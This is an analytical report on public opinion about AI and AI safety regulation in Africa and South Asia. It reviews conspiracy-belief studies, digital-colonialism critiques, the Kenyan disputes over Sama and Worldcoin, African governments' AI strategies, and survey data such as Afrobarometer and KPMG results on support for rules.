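In 2019, Kenya began registering people for the Huduma Namba, a single identity number linked to their fingerprints and photographs. The government planned to require it for many public services. Some Christians, including preachers, saw it as the "mark of the beast", which the Book of Revelation says people will need in order to buy or sell. Officials dismissed this idea.

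Other critics of the number had more ordinary worries. Nubian Kenyans, a minority who have long struggled to get identity papers, feared that the scheme would shut them out of public services, and human rights groups feared that the state would misuse the data. They went to court, and in 2020 the High Court ruled that the government needed proper legal safeguards before it could go ahead, and barred it from collecting DNA. In 2021 the court blocked the new identity cards because officials had not assessed the risks to people's data.

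A pollster who asked only whether people distrusted the Huduma Namba would have put the preacher and the human rights lawyer in the same group, even though their objections call for different responses. Better safeguards might satisfy the lawyer but would do little for someone who objects to the number itself. The same could happen with AI systems that use fingerprints or faces. Beliefs like the preacher's might partly explain why religious people were warier of AI than others in the 2021 World Risk Poll.

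### Are people who believe in conspiracies more afraid of AI?

Psychologists call the general tendency to see secret plots behind events "conspiracy mentality". *Conspiracy Mentality Predicts Public Opposition to Foreign Trade* notes that people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others, even contradictory ones.

Stein and colleagues measured conspiracy mentality and attitudes to AI in 298 Americans recruited on a website for paid tasks. People with a stronger conspiracy mentality tended to view AI less favourably. The correlation was −0.22, though with a sample of this size the true value is probably between about −0.11 and −0.33. Conspiracy mentality explained about 4% of the variation in attitudes beyond what age, gender and other personality traits explained.

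This effect is small. The average attitude was 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. For people one standard deviation more suspicious than average, the predicted score was about 3.4, still slightly favourable.

Half of the study's AI statements were positive and half negative, so any tendency to agree with every statement would mostly cancel out. The researchers also set out their predictions in advance. But the sample was skewed, since two-thirds of respondents were men and most had a degree. The conspiracy questionnaire also includes the statement that many important things happen "which the public is never informed about", and someone might agree with that without believing in conspiracy theories.

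In *Attitude Towards AI*, Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 281 people in the United Kingdom and 281 in the Arab world online, and found that people with stronger conspiracy beliefs were more afraid of AI. People who thought that explanations of AI's decisions were available were less afraid, which suggests that openness about those decisions might reduce fear. However, Stein and colleagues warn that committed conspiracy believers could take such openness as proof of a cover-up.

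The links look much stronger when researchers ask about conspiracies involving AI. For *Dark Future* (2025), Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues recruited 788 people in Turkey, with an average age of 25, through social media and online forums. Belief in AI conspiracies correlated at 0.51 with general conspiracy belief and at 0.56 to 0.65 with different kinds of anxiety about AI. In Zhao and colleagues' survey of 300 Americans, belief in AI conspiracies correlated at 0.63 with seeing AI as a threat to society.

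These larger numbers partly reflect overlapping questions. One statement in Lin and colleagues' questionnaire was that AI will surpass human intelligence and become capable of ruling humans. Some leading AI researchers take that possibility seriously, and it involves no secret plot. In the Turkish results, graduates also scored higher than people who had only finished high school (3.75 against 3.51 out of 5), whereas education usually goes with less conspiracy belief. The questionnaire may therefore have measured knowledge of the debate about AI as well as paranoia. People who tend to agree with statements regardless of content would also score high on both conspiracy belief and anxiety, which would inflate the correlation.

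Zhao and colleagues then ran three experiments to find out what causes belief in AI conspiracies. Each participant read about an imaginary AI system, either a shopping assistant or a banking chatbot. Depending on the version, the system worked by itself or needed user input, and it served either the company or its users. Participants then rated statements such as the claim that governments or corporations used the system to control society.

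| Average belief in an AI conspiracy (1 to 7) | Works by itself | Needs user input | Serves the company | Serves users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant, United States | 3.74 | 2.83 | 3.61 | 2.97 |
| Banking chatbot, United States | 3.13 | 2.59 | 3.10 | 2.60 |
| Shopping assistant, United States and China | 3.43 | 2.73 | 3.45 | 2.70 |

Conspiracy belief rose by about 0.5 to 0.9 points when the AI was more independent, and by about 0.5 to 0.75 points when it served the company instead of users. So the way people picture AI can change how conspiratorially they think about it, and the correlations in the other studies may reflect influence in both directions.

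Americans believed the AI conspiracy theories more than the Chinese did. This is further evidence that such beliefs are not limited to poorer countries, although some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to accuse their government of wrongdoing.

None of these studies includes people from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, so any claim about how conspiracy beliefs affect views of AI there is a guess based on small online samples from elsewhere.

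### Fear, distrust and disbelief

Conspiracy beliefs could make people more afraid of AI, which might increase their support for AI safety rules. They could also make people less trusting of those who would regulate AI, or convince them that companies or elites have invented the danger. Either of these would probably reduce support.

There is direct evidence only for an effect on fear of AI, and that effect seems modest. An effect on trust in regulators is plausible because questionnaires on conspiracy mentality include some questions about governments and secret organisations. But this overlap would also make a correlation between conspiracy mentality and trust in regulators partly circular. A better study would measure trust in a specific regulator, such as a national data protection office, and control for general trust in government.

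National polls suggest that many people believe in hidden rulers and also trust regulators. In Nigeria, 69% believed in a secret world government in 2021, and 79% trusted the United States to regulate AI in 2025. If both figures described the same population, at least 48% of Nigerians would hold both views. In India, where about half believed in a secret group and 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI, the minimum would be about 39%. The years and samples differ, so these overlaps are only illustrative, but conspiracy belief does not appear to have destroyed trust in AI regulators in either country.

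None of the studies above tested whether conspiracy believers think AI risk is an invention. The closest comparison is climate change. In 2020, an average of 22% of people across YouGov's 21 countries thought global warming was a hoax. The share was highest in Nigeria, at 31%, compared with 27% in the United States. In 2021, 45% of Trump voters believed it, compared with 7% of Biden voters. This belief seems to depend heavily on politics, and there's no sign yet that AI divides Africans or South Asians along political lines.

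Nigeria also shows that people can believe in hidden rulers without dismissing a warning. In the same 2020 survey, 78% of Nigerians believed in a secret world government, and at least 47% believed in it but did not believe that global warming was a hoax. Similarly, only a small minority of Nigerians (18%) said in the Africa CDC survey that Covid-19 didn't exist, though this was above the 6% average.

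Existing results could also obscure disbelief in AI risk that stems from conspiracy beliefs. Someone who thinks elites will use AI to enslave people would score as fearful, while someone who thinks elites made up the danger to keep AI for themselves might score as relaxed. In a simple correlation between conspiracy belief and fear, these opposite responses would cancel out.

A pollster could separate conspiracy beliefs from views of AI risk and trust in regulators by asking how likely AI is to cause serious harm, how much people trust a named regulator, and whether they agree that those who warn about AI are exaggerating on purpose. Half of the respondents would hear the last statement reversed, to measure how often people agree with a statement regardless of what it says. The pollster would also need to ask people who think the warnings are deliberately exaggerated why they think so, because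 someone who has noticed that certain companies would profit from strict rules is not necessarily a conspiracy theorist.

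## Is AI safety seen as a foreign agenda?

Some academic work supports the suspicion that big companies would profit from strict AI rules. Scholars from Africa and elsewhere have argued that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm AI is already doing, protects the leading companies and lets rich countries write rules for everyone else. These arguments grew out of a broader criticism, usually called digital colonialism, that foreign technology firms take data, labour and control from poorer countries in ways that resemble colonial rule.

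### Digital colonialism

Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, argues that Western technology companies, seeking profit, now use software and infrastructure to gain control over people similar to what colonial governments held by force. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images, and presented this as humanitarian aid. Birhane objects that Facebook gave itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about the continent's people.

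Birhane also argues that imported software keeps countries dependent. Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, and local firms mostly write add-ons for foreign products. Imported methods may also work poorly for local people. Mammograms reduce breast cancer deaths in rich countries, but physical examinations work better in sub-Saharan Africa because patients there are younger, the disease is often advanced by the time they see a doctor, and treatment is scarce. Birhane expects similar problems with medical AI designed elsewhere.

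Birhane says she rejects the business model of the big technology companies, not AI in general or even AI from the West. She praises a Kenyan researcher's system for spotting disease in cassava plants.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) briefly discuss AI catastrophe in *Decolonial AI*, while Birhane doesn't discuss it. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, a leading AI company owned by Google. The paper uses "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlive colonial rule, such as a few rich centres setting the terms for everyone else. One of its examples is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection laws there were weaker than in Britain. Researchers call this "ethics dumping", which means doing abroad what the law or public opinion would not allow at home.

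Mohamed and colleagues call the safety of very advanced AI a critical issue but argue that early guidelines on it left too much out. The Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up in California in 2017, covered autonomous weapons but did not mention that conflict zones in developing countries would face the risks first. The principles also did not address whose values they would represent. Mohamed and colleagues cite a review of AI ethics guidelines that found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia under-represented.

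### Kenyan data workers and Worldcoin

Two disputes in Kenya have made these arguments more concrete. One concerns Sama, an American outsourcing company with offices in Nairobi. In January 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had hired Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers. The workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour, and some said the work had traumatised them. Sama said it offered counselling and that workers could earn more. It ended the contract early.

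The filter was itself a safety measure. It protected users, most of them in richer countries at first, while people in Nairobi bore much of the burden. Someone has to teach a system what to block, so the filter wasn't necessarily a mistake, but OpenAI and Sama could have paid the workers more and looked after them better.

Sama also employed people in Nairobi to remove violent and abusive posts from Facebook. In 2022 a former moderator, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, over working conditions. More than 180 moderators later sued over their dismissal. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal disagreed and allowed the cases to proceed.

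Such work is common in the industry. Mohamed and colleagues describe "ghost workers" who label data for low pay in countries with weak labour laws, many of them former colonies. They also acknowledge that the work brings income and flexible hours. TIME quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru as saying that companies are making a "concerted effort" to hide these workers.

The other dispute is about Worldcoin, which was co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Worldcoin scans people's irises and gives each person a digital identity, meant to prove online that they are human and not an AI system. When it launched in July 2023, it offered Kenyans cryptocurrency worth about $50, and thousands queued in Nairobi. Kenya's government suspended the scans within about ten days, after roughly 350,000 people had registered.

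In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that Worldcoin had broken the country's data protection law. The company had not properly assessed the risks, and the judge held that people's consent was invalid because Worldcoin had induced it with cryptocurrency. The court ordered the company to delete the data.

The Worldcoin case fits the critics' account in some ways. A foreign company collected biometric data from people for whom $50 was a lot of money, to solve a problem that AI companies had largely created. But Spain's data protection authority also halted the scans in 2024, so the objections were not limited to former colonies. The long queues also suggest that many Kenyans did not see the offer as exploitation, or thought the money was worth it.

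### Does talk of catastrophe serve the powerful?

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the harshest version of the criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental task, to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people, and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much research on AI catastrophe.

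Gebru and Torres argue that discriminatory attitudes survive in these movements, and that people building AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups. But they too want AI to be safe. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can develop safety protocols for those, whereas nobody can fully test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

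In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything, since it covers a loosely connected set of beliefs. And even if some early AGI enthusiasts held ugly views, that wouldn't tell us whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. That history is better evidence about whom to trust with the technology.

Some people argue that safety rules protect leading companies because smaller competitors are less able to afford compliance. A $5 million licence would be a small expense for OpenAI but would ruin a start-up in Lagos. When Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI systems, critics suspected him of wanting to keep out competitors. However, whether a rule protects leading companies depends on how it is written, since lawmakers can exempt small developers. The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose AI, for instance,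 apply mainly to systems trained with enormous amounts of computing power. Leading companies have also opposed safety rules, as OpenAI did with a California bill in 2024.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In their online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the distraction claim for the public in those two countries. The experiments didn't test whether governments and research funders, who have limited budgets, neglect present harms.

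In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo argues that the global AI safety agenda overlooks harms in Africa. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a think tank, and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She distinguishes the risks of what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, from the risks of how people use it. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut out street traders who have no payslips, or a welfare system may leave people no way to appeal. Government AI safety institutes mostly test for the first kind of risk. Orembo calls those risks legitimate and wants the institutes to study both kinds.

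The same model can also be safe in one country and dangerous in another. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation had turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A nurse who relied on such a translation could kill a patient, but safety tests seldom include the languages concerned. Orembo adds that many safety measures work only if other institutions do. For example, a company's published risk report is much less useful where no regulator, court or journalist can act on it.

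### African researchers on catastrophic risk

Other African researchers reply that poorer countries have more to fear from advanced AI, so they should not leave the subject to rich countries. Several belong to the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a lead author of the fullest statement of this argument.

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) describes six dangers from AI systems that can match or surpass people at economically valuable work. Most of these dangers arise from weaknesses that many poorer countries already have.

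| Danger | Why poorer countries may be more exposed |
|---|---|
| Lost jobs and exports | They compete mainly on cheap labour |
| Deadlier wars | They have more armed conflicts |
| Lasting dictatorship | Their state institutions are often weak |
| Mass manipulation | People tend to trust technology |
| Loss of culture | Richer countries' cultures already dominate |
| AI that acts against human interests | No special reason: it could kill people anywhere |

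The economic danger to poor countries is the easiest to understand. Companies in rich countries send telephone sales and IT work abroad because wages there are low. If AI can do the work for even less, they will bring it home. They might later use AI-controlled robots to bring back factory work, which many poor countries have relied on to grow richer. Most of the profits from AI would go to rich countries and China, where developers build the most advanced systems.

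Some of the other dangers are harder to assess. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving governments in 2020, so cheap autonomous weapons could plausibly do more damage there than in Europe. But this is a forecast by Abungu and colleagues. Poor countries might also gain more than rich ones from AI doctors and teachers, as many people there seem to expect. The risk of human extinction doesn't support the claim of special exposure either, because everyone would die, though it does give every country a reason to want a say.

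Their fourth danger is that a government or company could more easily use AI to deceive people who readily trust technology. If so, the high enthusiasm for AI in opinion polls from countries like Nigeria would be a source of risk as well as a sign of hope.

The two sides have more in common than their dispute suggests. Birhane fears that a few foreign companies will control Africa's digital economy, and Abungu and colleagues have a similar fear about advanced AI. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) combines the two positions, taking large-scale risks seriously but warning that a narrow technical focus could overlook social and economic harm. Its proposals, summarised in AI4D's *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety*, include an African AI safety institute and safety tests in at least 25 African languages.

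Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, likewise want Africa to train its own experts so that it can take a larger part in international negotiations. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, an organiser of AI safety courses in Nigeria says that the people working on AI safety in Africa "can be counted on two hands" and that African officials join talks at the UN with little technical support.

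The post's appearance on this forum might confirm a critic's suspicions, because effective altruism is one of the movements that Gebru and Torres attack. Foreign networks clearly help to spread concern about AI catastrophe in Africa. But Africans have also learnt about epidemiology and human rights law through such networks, and where the arguments come from doesn't determine whether they are right.

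Researchers and governments in Asia also work on AI safety. In Beijing in 2024, senior Chinese computer scientists, including Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in signing a statement that called for limits on dangerous AI. In 2025 Singapore hosted a conference to agree on priorities for safety research, and India announced its own AI safety institute. AI safety is therefore not a purely Western concern, although Western institutions and companies still dominate the field.

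### What governments have said

African governments talk about AI mainly as a way to get richer. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read 35 speeches and statements by ten African governments and the African Union (AU), along with 13 national AI strategies or frameworks and the AU's own. All 13 countries gave development a high priority. Iluobe and Selvan rated attention to safety high in two countries, Nigeria and Morocco, medium or medium-high in five, and low in six.

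When governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs. Kenya's strategy names "data colonialism" and the power of technology platforms as problems, so the critics' language has reached at least one government. Few governments paid much attention to what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, which include AI systems that pursue harmful goals, dependence on foreign technology and the concentration of power in a few companies. Most governments therefore neglected some of the critics' main concerns as well as the risk of catastrophe.

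These ratings are rough because Iluobe and Selvan judged each document themselves and had only about three statements per government. Ethiopia scored medium-high on safety for its strategy but low for its speeches. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

Iluobe and Selvan only partly accept the common explanation that safety is a luxury poor countries can't yet afford. They point out that disinformation and surveillance are already doing damage, and that technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent. Lack of capacity matters too. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) cites a finding that only 26.8% of the states measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

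International agreements follow a similar pattern, with safety included but seldom first.

| | Safety | Access | Sovereignty and voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU Continental AI Strategy, July 2024 | Reducing risks is one of five focus areas | Skills, data, computing power and investment | AI that serves Africa's own priorities |
| Africa Declaration on AI, April 2025 | Ethical and trustworthy AI | A proposed $60 billion fund | Sovereignty as a guiding principle; an Africa AI Council |
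| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | One of seven working groups | Wider sharing of AI resources | First summit of its series in a developing country |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created August 2025 | Scientific assessments of risk | Help for countries with little capacity | All UN members can take part in the Dialogue |

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series that Britain began in 2023. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. The change of name reflects a real change of emphasis, but France made it before India did, so poorer countries alone don't explain it.

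Safety also stayed on the agenda in New Delhi, where AI companies made voluntary promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input*, these aim to produce more evidence on the use and safety of advanced AI in the Global South, along with suitable tests. The centre wants companies to carry them out more fully. It also asked the UN to discuss market dominance and unequal access to AI as a separate topic.

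The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Orembo reports that a Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. A South African speaker demanded rules that reflect the realities of developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure. In Orembo's account, these speakers objected to who was writing the standards and what evidence they were based on, but none argued against having standards.

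Their governments might still refuse to sign rules they had no part in writing. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because they felt it ignored their priorities. Governments could likewise reject an AI safety treaty drafted in Washington, London and Beijing, even if they share its aims.

### Does the public share the critics' view?

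Birhane, who did not claim to speak for most Africans, complained that foreign technology "receives applause and rarely faces resistance". She said that at a large conference in Morocco, excitement drowned out the few people who mentioned possible harms.

Afrobarometer has not asked about digital colonialism, but it has asked whether foreign powers have a good or bad influence. The table compares the Round 10 averages from Ghambi, Torsu and Logan (2026), *Popular perceptions of Russia lag, even as its influence grows across Africa*, with figures for Tunisia and Liberia, which differ sharply. The Tunisian figures come from Adou (2026), *Tunisians divided on international trade, wary of Western influence*, and the Liberian figures from Coker and Twum (2026), *Liberians back regional institutions and open trade*.

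| % of adults | 38-country average | Tunisia | Liberia |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's influence is positive | 62 | 43 | 79 |
| US influence is positive | 52 | 11 | 86 |
| EU influence is positive | 50 | 22 | 78 |
| Former colonial power's influence is positive | 41 | 12 (France) | Not asked |
| African countries should have more say in world bodies | 71 | 82 | 80 |

On average, Africans view all four of these powers more positively than negatively. Former colonial powers have the highest share of negative views, at 31%, compared with 20% for the United States and 17% each for China and the EU. Colonial history may well be part of the reason, although recent quarrels with France in West Africa could also explain it. In 24 countries that Afrobarometer surveyed in 2019–21 and again later, the share of people with a positive view of the United States fell from 60% to 54%.

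Africans who view one foreign power positively tend to view the others positively too, and Ghambi and colleagues conclude that Africans don't feel they have to choose sides. This is relevant to digital colonialism because the companies that worry critics are mostly American and increasingly Chinese, and both countries are more popular than the former colonial rulers. This pattern also fits Pew's finding that Nigerians and Kenyans trusted both the United States and China to regulate AI.

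Tunisia is closer to what the critics might expect. In Afrobarometer's March 2024 survey, most Tunisians saw American (57%) and French (63%) influence as negative. The survey took place during the war in Gaza, which probably worsened opinion of Western governments. An AI safety rule seen as American or French might be unpopular there.

Demand for a greater African say in international bodies like the United Nations is high almost regardless of what people think of the West. Afrobarometer's *African insights 2026* (2026) reports average support of 71% across 38 countries. Tunisians and Liberians were about equally likely to want a greater say, though Liberians were 75 percentage points more likely to welcome American influence. In Liberia, 80% wanted a greater say and 86% approved of American influence, so at least 66% held both views.

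A tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content may have inflated the Liberian result, since similar shares of Liberians (75% to 77%) agreed that the African Union and their regional bloc already take Liberia's interests into account. The Tunisian demand looks firmer. Tunisians distinguished more between the statements, with only 51% to 53% agreeing that the equivalent bodies take Tunisia's interests into account, and 57% strongly agreed that Africa needs a greater say in the world, compared with 28% of Liberians.

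The Google-funded survey of educated people in five African countries comes closest to testing the critics' view directly. Many respondents expected AI to empower rich countries at Africa's expense but would still trust it in medicine. There seems to be no comparable survey for South Asia.

Wanting a voice is therefore weak evidence that someone opposes safety rules. A Senegalese teacher, for example, may want Africa to have more power at the UN so that it can demand stricter rules for American companies. Asunka and English, of Afrobarometer and the Canadian think tank CIGI, also ask for a part in writing the rules when they say that Africans must not be passive recipients of foreign technology "or of governance frameworks" for it.

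Climate change is a useful comparison because rich countries caused most of that problem too. Among Africans who have heard of climate change, the share who say rich countries bear the main responsibility for limiting it rose by 14 percentage points between 2021–23 and 2024–25. Afrobarometer found that people still wanted their own governments to act and supported investment in renewable energy, though they were less keen on policies that would raise household costs. Support for action on AI may be weaker, since half of Africans say droughts have become more severe where they live, while few have seen a dangerous AI system.

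## How much public support is there for AI safety rules?

Most people who take part in surveys on AI, in the West and elsewhere, say they want it regulated. The largest body of evidence is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), an online survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Its Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and well educated. Overall, 70% of respondents thought AI regulation was needed, 17% thought it was not and 13% were unsure. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) call this a "strong public mandate" in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*. But the answers depend heavily on the wording, and Indians gave nearly opposite answers to different pollsters.

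### Do people think AI needs rules?

India was the only one of the 47 countries where fewer than half of respondents (48%) agreed that AI regulation was needed. The next lowest share was 57%, in the United Arab Emirates, and the highest was 86%, in Finland.

The survey also asked people to rate four statements about whether existing rules and safeguards were adequate. On average, 73% of Indians agreed that they were, as did 70% of Nigerians and 67% to 69% of people in China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt. The share was 52% in South Africa, 29% in the United States and 23% in Finland and Japan.

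Respondents' views on whether AI rules were adequate had little to do with the laws in their countries. The EU's AI Act applies in Finland, while India, Nigeria and Egypt had no general AI law at the time. Across all the countries, 83% of respondents knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI where they lived, so at least 26% considered the rules adequate without knowing of any.

More than half of respondents in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE also agreed that there was already too much regulation of AI. They may really object to regulation, or their answers may reflect acquiescence, a tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which seems to have affected Ipsos's Indian results in 2025.

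The tendency to agree with survey statements may even explain why only 48% of Indians said that regulation was needed. Across the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, 71% said in 2024 that regulation was needed, but the published average score was 2.6 on what appears to be a seven-point scale. If 71% of people had scored at least 5, the average would have been at least 3.8. The score therefore probably comes from a statement that regulation is *not* needed, which the researchers reversed when they reported the percentages. If so, a respondent who agreed with every statement would count as an opponent of regulation, and the 48% figure would understate Indian support.

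*Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) reports on a joint survey by Carleton University, the Canadian think tank CIGI and Ipsos. The survey covered 13,515 internet users in 16 countries in February and March 2025 and asked whether they agreed that "my government needs to do more to regulate AI".

| % of internet users, early 2025 | Strongly agree that government needs to do more | Agree in total | Trust AI |
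|---|---|---|---|
| Africa (Kenya and South Africa) | 51 | 86 | 76 |
| Asia-Pacific | 35 | 81 | 57 |
| Europe | 35 | 81 | 41 |
| Latin America | 36 | 80 | 59 |
| North America | 35 | 80 | 31 |

Total agreement hardly differs between regions, although trust in AI differs by up to 45 points. Agreeing with the survey statement meant supporting regulation, and some people tend to agree with any statement, so these figures probably overstate support, perhaps most of all in Africa. Still, people can like AI and also want rules for it, since at least 62% of the Kenyans and South Africans surveyed both trusted AI and wanted their government to do more.

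In an article on the same survey in *Ipsos Global Survey*, Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025) explain this by arguing that people welcome new technology because they believe good governance will hold someone accountable. That is plausible, but the published results don't test it. They also attribute the African figures to "Africa and the Middle East", though no Middle Eastern country took part.

Support is high for specific rules that place no burden on respondents. The Ipsos AI Monitor (2025) found that 79% of people across 30 countries, and 67% of Indians, thought products and services using AI should have to disclose it. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 88% wanted laws to stop the spread of AI-generated misinformation.

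Support for AI rules falls when people have to give something up for them. In Google's 2025 survey, people had to choose between advancing science through AI and protecting industries through regulation. An average of 58% chose innovation and 41% chose regulation, according to Stanford HAI. Nigerians were the least likely of the 21 nationalities to choose regulation, at 29%. Indians were the most likely, at 54%, followed by South Africans at 53%.

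India therefore ranked last in support for regulation in one survey and first in another. Both samples were online and the interviews were less than a year apart, so a real change of that size is unlikely. Respondents can't agree with everything when they have to choose between two options, which is a reason to give the 54% more weight. But that question was about protecting industries, so a respondent could choose innovation and still want companies to test their models for dangerous abilities.

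Tick-box surveys also show little about why people want rules. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* describes Global Dialogues, in which people explain their views through an AI-run discussion tool. More than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part over seven rounds, an average of fewer than 900 per round, or about a dozen per country if every country took part each time. The project can bring out arguments that pollsters miss, but its samples are too small to measure how many Kenyans or Pakistanis support a rule.

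### Catastrophe, slowing down and a treaty

The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey found 70% support for AI regulation, but this can't be read as support for rules to prevent human extinction or the loss of control over advanced AI. The 13 risks listed in the survey include hacking, job loss, misinformation and system failure, but neither of those dangers.

A poll by the British research firm Public First covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that losing human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by criminals or other bad actors. Many respondents described AI "taking control". This is good evidence that the fear is widespread among people who answer such polls, but the report doesn't break it down by country,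 so it may be much more common in Canada than in Nigeria.

Hampson and colleagues asked how far people trusted different kinds of AI. Across the 16 countries, 51% trusted AI built for narrow tasks, 46% trusted AI that would match humans on most tasks, and 40% trusted "artificial super intelligence", which would surpass humans on almost all tasks. Trust fell as capability rose, as safety advocates would expect, but the drop was small. Nobody had built a super intelligence, so the 40% figure suggests that many people were reacting to the word "intelligence" or to technology in general.

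The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked people in 47 countries who should regulate AI, which is the closest available question to one about a treaty. International laws and regulation were the most popular of the five options, with 76% support overall and between 60% and 86% in each country. Fewer people supported regulation by their own government or existing regulators (69%) or by a new independent regulator (64%).

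Support for international rules was at least 60% even in India, where 48% said that regulation was needed, so at least 12% of Indian respondents endorsed international rules without agreeing that AI needed regulation. People could endorse every kind of regulator at once, and 65% wanted the AI industry to have a role. These answers show that few people object to international rules in principle, but not that they would accept foreign inspectors in their country's data centres or a treaty drafted by the United States and China alone.

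None of these questions is about whether governments should slow AI down, either. General support for regulation doesn't show that people want a slowdown, because they may want rules so that they can use AI with more confidence. In Nigeria and Turkey, 89% of respondents said that safeguards such as human oversight and clear accountability would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Nigerians' strong preference for innovation over protecting industries also suggests that it would be hard to win support for a slowdown there. A fair question would mention the downside of a delay, for example by asking whether companies should hold back more powerful models until independent experts judge them safe, even if new medicines arrive later.

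### Support and priority

People can support a rule without caring much whether their government adopts it. In the Public First poll, just over a third of respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between powerful countries.

Afrobarometer's results look very different. Interviewers asked 50,961 people in 38 African countries to name up to three of the most important problems their government should address. *La plupart des Africains restent confrontés à des difficultés économiques* (Chingwete, Cumanzala and Kaunda, 2026) reports the results for 2024 and 2025.

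| Problem | % naming it among their top three |
|---|---|
| Health | 38 |
| Unemployment | 33 |
| Cost of living, education, roads and infrastructure, water | 23 each |
| Crime and insecurity | 16 |
| Electricity, food shortages | 14 each |
| Poverty | 10 |
| Corruption, economic management, farming | 8 each |
| Wages and incomes | 5 |

AI isn't among the 14 problems listed in these surveys. 65% of respondents said that they or a family member had gone without medical care at least once in the past year, and 58% had gone without enough food. People who lack medical care or food are unlikely to name AI as one of their country's three main problems, whatever they think of it.

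The two polls reached different people and asked different questions. Public First asked about worries over the next five years, while Afrobarometer asked what the government should fix. People are also more likely to pick an item when a pollster mentions it. If Public First showed respondents a list that included AI, some of the third who picked it would not have thought of it unprompted. The Afrobarometer question is the better guide to what African voters will reward or punish at an election.

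Voters can give AI safety rules a low priority without opposing them. That might even help a government pass technical rules, since few voters would be angry about them. But it also means few would notice if ministers left a new regulator without staff or a company persuaded parliament to drop a testing requirement.

AI is most likely to become a higher public priority because of its effect on jobs. In most countries in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, people worried most about hacking or the loss of human contact. In China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, job loss was the top worry or tied for the top. People in emerging economies were also more likely to say they had seen or experienced job losses caused by AI (46%, against 34% in advanced economies). A third of Africans already name unemployment as a priority, so a politician there could probably win more attention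 for rules about layoffs than for rules about dangerous models. But the two kinds of rule have little in common, and winning support for one might not help the other.

Data location is another concern that might attract more support. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, more than three-quarters of Public First's respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country. A government could meet that demand by building data centres at home without making any AI system safer.

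### Does distrust of government raise or lower demand for rules?

People who distrust their government seem unlikely to want it to regulate AI. For example, a trader in Lagos who expects officials to demand bribes for AI licences has good reason to oppose licensing.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer concluded in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010) that people in distrustful countries want more regulation even though they know their officials are corrupt.

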